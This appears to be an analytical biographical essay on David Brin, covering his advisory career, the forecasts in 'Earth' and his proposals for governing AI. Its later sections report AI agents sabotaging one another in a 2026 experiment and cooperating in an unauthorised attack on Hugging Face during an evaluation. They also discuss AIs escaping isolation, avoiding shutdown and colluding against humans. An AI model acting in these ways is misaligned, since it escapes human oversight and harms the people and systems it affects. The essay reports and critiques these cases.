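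Brin sometimes describes the programme's work as if the council had a larger part in it. In *More space news!*, Brin (2026) wrote, "At NIAC we funded the first work on what became the Starshade," a screen that would block a star's light so that telescopes could see its planets. The astronomer Webster Cash did that work in the mid-2000s with funding from the earlier version of NIAC, years before Brin joined. Turner and colleagues give other examples of the programme's influence, including the two small spacecraft that relayed signals from NASA's InSight probe as it landed on Mars in 2018. They credit the engineers who proposed the ideas rather than the council's advice.

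### Other advisory work

The rest of Brin's advisory career is harder to assess. According to his website, he consults for intelligence and defence agencies "almost annually", and his CV lists the CIA, the US Air Force, the National Reconnaissance Office and Sandia National Laboratory. In one Air Force project, experts known as "Oracles" spent six months forecasting the service's possible futures. Two people quoted in Brin's biography, one from the Department of Defense and one from the World Future Society, say that all the experts worked unpaid.

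His corporate clients include Google, Microsoft, IBM, Boeing and Procter & Gamble. His CV describes this work as "top level corporate talks", while other pages on his website call some of it consultation. The two differ because a company can hire a speaker without asking for advice. For Boeing's centenary, for example, he described the next hundred years of aviation, according to *the public speaking and consulting of DAVID BRIN, Ph.D*. The same page lists seven talks in 2024, including one for the Australian War College on human augmentation and a keynote at RSA, a large computer security conference.

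Brin also has a long connection with the University of California, San Diego, where he earned his doctorate. His CV calls him a co-founder of its Arthur C. Clarke Center for Human Imagination, while his biography says he "helped to establish" it. Both date this to 2013, and the CV lists him as a visiting scholar at the university from that year.

| Role | Dates given | Where the information comes from |
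|---|---|---|
| NIAC External Council | From 2010 or 2011 | NASA and Brin |
| Planetary Society adviser | From 1997 | The Planetary Society and Brin, who gives the date |
| Clarke Center co-founder | 2013 | Brin |
| Visiting scholar, UC San Diego | From 2013 | Brin |
| Corporate and defence consulting | From 1990 | Brin |

There is no documented case of Brin's advice changing what an agency or company did. This is not surprising for defence work, much of which is secret, and a talk may influence people without leaving a record. But his client list is better evidence of demand for him as a speaker than of the results of his advice.

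Brin has also tried to put his ideas about argument into software. In October 2006 he received US patent 7,124,372, "Interactive communication between a plurality of users", which covers ways to make online discussion more like talking in person. In a crowded room, people can follow one conversation, half-hear another and decide which deserves their attention, but a simple chat window shows every message the same way. Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page links the patent to Epocene Communications, a company Brin reportedly founded in 2000.

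### How good were the forecasts in *Earth*?

Much of the demand for Brin as a speaker comes from his reputation for prediction, which rests heavily on *Earth*. NASA's profile says the novel "foreshadowed global warming, cyberwarfare" and the World Wide Web. But the wording nearly matches Brin's own biography, including the wrong publication year of 1989, so the profile is weaker support than it looks. The magazine *Government Technology* introduced him with much the same sentence.

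The novel's best forecast is its computer network. In 2038, people get news and video through linked pages, argue in public forums and use software to filter out junk messages. The ingredients already existed when Brin was writing. Ted Nelson had coined the word "hypertext" in the 1960s, Usenet had carried public discussions since 1980, and Tim Berners-Lee proposed what became the Web in March 1989. Brin deserves credit for foreseeing that ordinary people would use such a network every day. He was wrong about the form of its addresses, which are clumsy strings of numbers in the book.

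The claim about global warming is the weakest, since the subject was already in the news. The climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate in June 1988 that warming had begun, and governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that year. Brin added a picture of life in a warmer world, with rising seas, refugees and sanctuaries for endangered species. Attacks through computer networks were not new either. The Morris worm had disabled thousands of machines in November 1988, and John Brunner had imagined something similar in *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), which Brin quotes at the start of *The Transparent Society*.

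Brin claims at least fifteen successful predictions in *Earth*. Some of these claims are generous. One is the break-up of the Soviet Union, but Lithuania had already declared independence by the spring of 1990. Another is the failure of levees on the Mississippi, but most of the breaches that flooded New Orleans in 2005 were along canals. Cameras in glasses, and glasses that overlay information on the wearer's view, are better examples.

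The larger events of the plot have not happened. They include the loss of an artificial black hole inside the Earth and a war in which most of the world fights Switzerland to expose the fortunes that corrupt rulers hid in its banks. The war shows that Brin was already thinking about secrecy and power eight years before *The Transparent Society*. The novel is set in 2038, which is still twelve years away, and not everything in it was presented as a prediction. But *Earth* contains so many details about the future that nobody could judge Brin's accuracy as a forecaster without counting the failures as well as the successes.

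### Contrary Brin

Since 2004 Brin has published most of his commentary on his blog, *Contrary Brin*. In one week in August 2026 he posted about competition between AI systems (Brin (2026), *AI-volution in our sudden, CAImbrian Explosion*), space, and how the number of men who fathered children collapsed after farming spread (Brin (2026), *Y-Chromosome Bottlenecks and Making Peace with the Awful Human Past*).

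The blog is at its best when Brin applies his physics. In the August space post, he examines a proposal to hang a city from an asteroid in geosynchronous orbit, where one orbit takes as long as one rotation of the Earth. He points out that such an orbit is centred on the equator, so the city could not stay above New York. It would also need a counterweight higher up, and would face drag as it swung through the air. He can be hasty outside his own field. In the post about early farmers, he blames the collapse on raiding and killing, and dismisses a less violent explanation as "a desperate grab at narrative shifting".

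Brin regularly writes about politics, and he introduced the space news as "another non-political post". On his website, he warns readers not to expect a standard party line and calls the posts "incendiary". He fiercely criticises the Republican Party, though he also scolds Democrats for poor tactics. He turned some of this material into *Polemical Judo* (2019), a self-published book of arguments and tactics for Donald Trump's opponents. He likes to challenge people to bet money on their factual claims, in an attempt to bring some market discipline to political argument.

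A loyal group of commenters carries on long arguments under the blog's posts, often with Brin himself. He invites disagreement, and tells visitors to his website that by arguing rationally they are "voting, implicitly, for a civilization that values open minds". This fits his belief in criticism, although a blog run by one of the debaters is not the kind of neutral arena he recommends.

Brin was still writing *Contrary Brin* and a Substack newsletter in late 2026. He also appeared elsewhere, including as a guest on Space.com's *This Week In Space podcast* (2026) in June. On 21 November, in *Mighty Cool Science Fiction News*, Brin (2026) celebrated a Booker Prize for M. John Harrison's science fiction novel *The End of Everything*. He wrote that he had "lived to see it", recalling that New York's literary magazines used to take turns attacking the genre every year.

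## How did Brin come to write about AI, and what does he argue?

In 1969, as an undergraduate at Caltech, Brin heard the poet Richard Brautigan read "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace", which imagines computers looking after people and animals. Brin still quotes the poem when he writes about artificial intelligence. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, a Re-Creative podcast episode about the poem, he predicts that AI will be sapient by 2030. He first explored such machines in his fiction.

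### Artificial minds in the fiction

*Earth* (1990) ends with a mind taking shape in the planet's computer network. "Stones of Significance" (1998) is about beings, part human and part AI, who puzzle over the nature of their existence. According to *Stones of Significance by David Brin (1998)* (Wyle, 2023), Brin considers the story relevant to the regulation of AI.

*Foundation's Triumph* (1999) influenced his views more directly. Isaac Asimov's robots obey Three Laws, which forbid them to harm people, require them to follow orders, and let them protect themselves only when the first two laws allow it. In Asimov's later books, the cleverest robots reinterpret the laws and secretly manage humanity for its own good. Brin had to tie these books together, and he says in *Ah, the Unabomber…* that the work taught him that attempts to program in compulsory ethics "will never work". A plot is weak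 evidence about real machines, since Asimov needed his laws to go wrong to have a story, but Brin later gave better reasons.

Brin's novel *Existence* (2012) has robots that grow up in human homes. It also introduces the Mauldin Test, in a passage reprinted in his essay *How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* Under this test, one sign of real intelligence in a machine could be a sudden refusal to design a successor, because the machine might not want to make itself obsolete. Many people instead expect a runaway process in which each AI designs a cleverer one.

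### From the singularity to six paths

Brin also argued about AI outside his novels. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people, including Brin, to comment on the *singularity*, the novelist Vernor Vinge's idea that greater-than-human intelligence would make the future impossible to predict. Hanson writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that 13 did. Brin described three possible futures: a singularity, self-destruction, or a retreat to a more traditional society that discourages risky research.

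In "Singularities and Nightmares", an essay from the mid-2000s, Brin divided the first of these into a good singularity and a bad one. *Singularity visions* (2009), a blog post announcing him as a guest writer, lists the resulting four futures and quotes an email in which he complained that his singularity friends thought him "an awful grouch", while his conservative friends thought him "a godmaker freak".

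*How Might Artificial Intelligence Come About?* (about 2017) surveys six ways to build an AI. Engineers could design its reasoning by hand, train it by trial and error, or combine many simple systems and see what emerges. They could also copy the human brain, enhance living people and animals, or put a machine in a small body and raise it as a child. Brin argues that the last approach deserves more attention because childhood is the only method known to have produced intelligence, perhaps twenty billion times. He most feared that a mind would emerge unplanned from Wall Street's trading programs, which firms develop in secret and design to be predatory.

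The essay called 2016 and 2017 a likely watershed for machine learning, the approach that produced today's leading systems, while raising robots like children has contributed little so far.

### The robotic empathy crisis

Brin's best-known forecast about AI is the *robotic empathy crisis*, in which programs would claim to be sentient and win human sympathy whether or not they were conscious. In *Soon, Humanity Won't Be Alone in the Universe*, Brin (2022) recalls predicting in a 2017 keynote at World of Watson, an IBM conference, that the crisis would come in five years.

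The year given for the talk is almost certainly wrong. *The Crises of Technology Progress*, published by the Australian Computer Society on 12 January 2017, already quotes the talk, and Penn's *What I Learned at World of Watson* described the conference in October 2016. The difference matters because a five-year forecast made in October 2016 would have expired before the event that Brin's supporters say fulfilled it.

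VentureBeat's *Futurist David Brin* quotes his prediction, made at The AI Conference in San Francisco in 2017, that "within three to five years" there would be entities that claimed to be enslaved and would "sob and demand their rights". He expected thousands of people to protest in the streets on their behalf. He added that if 60% of people were not fooled, the machines' makers would study that group's reactions to find out why.

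In June 2022, just inside this deadline, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Brin responded with the 2022 essay, first published in *Newsweek*. He wrote that he hardly cared whether LaMDA had crossed some threshold, because the problem lay in human nature. People had found the chatbot Eliza compelling in the 1960s even after seeing its simple table of replies. He also asked whether beings that can copy themselves without limit should be allowed to vote.

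| Part of the forecast | What had happened by the end of 2022 |
|---|---|
| Programs claim to be sentient and want rights | Correct: LaMDA called itself a person |
| They win human sympathy | Partly correct: Lemoine took up LaMDA's cause, but most experts and the public did not |
| Thousands protest in the streets | Wrong: there were no mass protests |
| Makers study the sceptics to win them over | Not in this case: Google rejected the claim and put Lemoine on leave |

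*The AI Empathy Crisis*, an Algorithmic Bridge newsletter article written after the LaMDA affair, concluded "We're not there yet", but predicted that easy access to chatbots would bring the crisis closer. In February 2023, the announcement for *The First Robotic Empathy Crisis*, a podcast interview with Brin (Ventura, 2023), said that the crisis had happened the week before, in a discussion that included Microsoft's Bing chatbot. By April 2026, Brin reported, even the biologist Richard Dawkins was asking what more a machine could do to show that it was conscious.

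Brin's prediction that convincing claims of sentience would come before any agreement about consciousness has held up well, but the timing and scale he predicted have not. He is too generous when he says, on the web page *DAVID BRIN looks at science and technology*, that the AI revolution is happening "EXACTLY on the predicted schedule".

### Three assumed forms and a fourth

The empathy crisis is about how people will react to AI, while Brin's larger argument is about how to stop powerful AIs from abusing their power. He thinks this argument holds whether or not they are conscious. He set out much of the background in 2022 in *Neohelicon*, a journal of comparative literature, where he wrote that many stories about dangerous AI are essentially about the fear of a new feudalism. He also wrote that flat systems, in nature and in human societies, have been healthier and more creative than ones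 ruled from above.

*Wired* published "Give Every AI a Soul-- or Else" in July 2023. In *Can dumb apes plan for future AI demigods?*, Brin (2023) summarises it on his blog. His shortest version appears in *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?*, by Brin, Hanson, Godwin and others, a collection of brief essays in the magazine *Reason*. He says that AI developers take one of three outcomes for granted:

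- A couple of dozen companies and governments keep control of AI, like lords in rival castles.
- AIs spread across the network without borders, like an invasive species.
- They merge into a single ruler, like Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

He thinks all three end badly, since none leaves rivals who are free to hold an AI to account.

The list is less exhaustive than Brin suggests. In another version of the list, the second form is government regulation, which he compares to a king trying to keep up with his lords' warriors. Other writers have imagined different arrangements. Hanson's essay in the *Reason* collection treats future AIs as humanity's descendants, who will inherit much of our culture and whom we should indulge even if they come to differ from us.

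Brin's alternative is *individuation*, giving each powerful AI a separate, traceable identity so that it can be held responsible and can compete with others. The proposal has four steps:

1. People and businesses refuse to deal with AIs that cannot show who they are, just as they ask strangers for identification.
2. AIs earn electricity, memory, processing power or access to other resources by exposing one another's faults, including faults that humans would miss.
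3. AIs that grow more capable and behave well may reproduce, but only by splitting into smaller ones, so that none becomes too big to challenge. Brin admits that this step "could be tricky".
4. Ordinary people get help from AIs of their own. At the 2017 conference, he suggested that campaigning organisations could hire an AI to watch the others.

This applies the reciprocal accountability of *The Transparent Society* to competing AIs. Brin compares them to lawyers, whom he calls "hypersmart organic predators". A client who doesn't understand the law can hire a lawyer who does, and the other side's lawyer has every reason to point out the hired lawyer's mistakes. Similarly, people would not have to understand a superhuman AI if an equally clever rival could profit by explaining what it was doing.

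The comparison is weakest on identity. A lawyer is one person, whom a court can fine or disbar, but a program can run on many machines at once. In May 2026 a reader of Brin's blog said he could not understand what makes an AI an individual if it doesn't run on its own hardware. Another reader replied that people also live partly in the minds of those who love them, but that doesn't help a regulator decide which copy of a program to punish.

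### Why not rely on ethics, kill switches or a pause?

Brin objects to built-in ethics mainly because he thinks a clever enough machine will interpret its rules to suit itself. As he puts it, "smart AIs will still become lawyers." He also points out that priests have preached good behaviour for thousands of years without restraining the worst kings and lords. In *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities*, Brin (2026) adds that AIs taught human values will find countless examples in their training data of people ignoring those values.

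Brin's second argument is the weakest, because developers can change how a model behaves by training it, whereas a priest could only plead with a king. Training methods are imperfect, so Brin is right that nobody should depend on them alone. But his own scheme would work better with AIs that had learned some honesty.

Brin argues against isolation and kill switches on evolutionary grounds. If companies seal off their AIs, he says, they reward any AI that escapes or avoids being shut down, and the escapees become the ancestors of all later ones. He wants to reward good behaviour instead. This is a change of emphasis from 2017, when he recommended keeping the most advanced AIs on "islands" cut off from the internet, though he called it a temporary fix.

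In *AI Risks, Jobs and the Future of Humanity*, an excerpt adapted from *Ailien Minds* and published in Metro Silicon Valley, Brin explains his doubts about a pause in AI development. He accepts that one scientific moratorium worked, the pause in genetic engineering associated with the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which he had also held up as a model for deciding whether to send messages to aliens. He argues that it succeeded because the laboratories were few, well known and willing to agree. He sees no such consensus in AI, where trillions of dollars are at stake and some of the work is secret. He adds that a forced pause could drive talented people into secret laboratories, as American anti-communism in the 1950s drove the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen to China.

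In the excerpt, Brin misdates the petition for a moratorium to early 2025. He seems to mean the open letter that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak signed, which came out in March 2023. His argument is reasonable, but it works better against a worldwide ban than against limits on the largest projects, because the data centres that train leading models are much harder to hide than a genetics laboratory.

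### Collusion, arms races and referees

The AIs might, however, conspire against humans instead of informing on one another. Brin answers that people will control the mines, factories and power grids for a long time, so AIs will compete for human favour. This is sensible, and competition authorities break up cartels in a similar way. They offer leniency to the first company that confesses, which makes it risky for any member to trust the rest. But the method needs members with separate interests, which copies of the same program may not have, and humans who can tell true accusations from false ones.

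Brin concedes that a very clever AI might invent a plot by a rival and then take credit for saving everyone. His defence is to have many different kinds of AI. He also asks why an AI that pretended to care about people by actually looking after them would ever stop, though it might do so once it no longer needed their factories and power stations.

Rivalry could also turn into an arms race. *Singularity principles*, a set of notes on superintelligence that doesn't name Brin, argues that AIs may fear attack from one another, especially if an advance would briefly put one of them ahead, and so have a motive to strike first. When a reader of Brin's blog raised the danger of an arms race and said that competition needs "rules and referees", Brin agreed "at all levels". He added that politics is how people compete to agree on such rules, and that the results have been imperfect but better than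 any alternative.

So the proposal depends on somebody making and enforcing the rules. In the same discussion, a reader called Michael Rush gave half of the *Wired* essay to Pi, a chatbot, and posted the resulting criticisms, which included the question of who would oversee the overseers. Brin missed the opening line explaining that the criticisms came from a chatbot and replied point by point, at one stage writing "Keep trying". After several hundred words he became suspicious without being prompted, and asked whether anyone else suspected a robot.

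He answered that law and mutual accountability already restrain powerful people, though they often fail, and that he could offer no guarantees. He hopes AIs will see for themselves that fair competition produced them and is worth keeping, but that doesn't address the companies that own them. Brin says rivalry is impossible while a corporation controls the AIs, so the owners would have to give up some control over products that cost them billions. If customers insist on identification, companies might give AIs names and serial numbers, but that would not make the AIs independent. Brin also doubts that governments will regulate AI tightly unless a disaster forces them to, so it is hard to see who would set up his arena in time.

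### What AI agents did in 2026

In an Anthropic experiment in the summer of 2026, three AI agents worked on the same software project with incompatible instructions, and nobody told them about one another. They assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another more and more aggressively. In his August post on AI competition, Brin took this as confirmation that agents will prey on each other unless people give them good incentives. Anthropic's researchers wrote that agents lack the tools humans use to coordinate, such as norms and reputations, and Brin said he would add "incentives" and "accountability".

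The experiment supports Brin's warning better than his remedy. It showed that rivalry alone doesn't make agents watch each other for anyone's benefit but their own. It didn't test whether a referee or a reward for exposing a rival's faults would have helped, because it had neither.

The other event came in July, when OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that many of the agents had cooperated in the attack, which nobody had authorised.

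This is a more serious problem for Brin, because his scheme fails if AIs side with one another rather than inform on one another. He could fairly reply that these AIs were not the individuated rivals he has in mind, since they all belonged to one company and had no reward for informing. He had already accepted in the August post that agents will cooperate when they have prey to share. But anyone who tried his scheme would have to ensure that AIs gained more by betraying the others than by joining them, and neither event shows that this is possible.

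### *Ailien Minds* and its reception

Brin brought these arguments together in *Ailien Minds*, which went on sale on 9 March 2026. In *Want perspective & maybe wisdom re: AI?*, Brin (2026) explains that he published it himself because his usual publishers would have taken six months to a year, and he wanted to revise it as the field changed. The book's twelve chapters run from evolution and earlier technological revolutions to consciousness and immortality, and it ends with a reprint of "Stones of Significance". Short asides appear between the chapters, some of them addressed to AIs that may read the book, and in the first Brin asks them not to destroy all humans.

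The *Metro Silicon Valley* excerpt suggests both the book's range and its main weakness. It covers the worries of more than a dozen other people, but none of them at length. Brin is more interesting when he spends longer on an idea, as when he suggests that a basic income could be combined with work people take pride in, and gives the spread of nail salons as an example.

The book has had little independent attention. The Basic Income Earth Network covered it in one paragraph of *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Basic Income (BI)* (2026). The reviewer found the asides "fascinating" and correctly identified competition between individual AIs as the book's answer to the doom scenario, but did not assess whether such competition would work. Brin also posted a chatbot's review in *ChatGPT attempts to summarize and review my new book 'ailien minds!'* (2026) and warned readers that such systems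 tend to flatter.

AI researchers do not seem to have taken up individuation, and Brin has complained that even the smartest of them don't discuss it. But some have worked on a similar idea. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AIs to debate each other in front of a human judge, so that each would have a reason to expose the other's errors. Their proposal is much easier to test than Brin's because the debaters don't need a legal identity, property or offspring.
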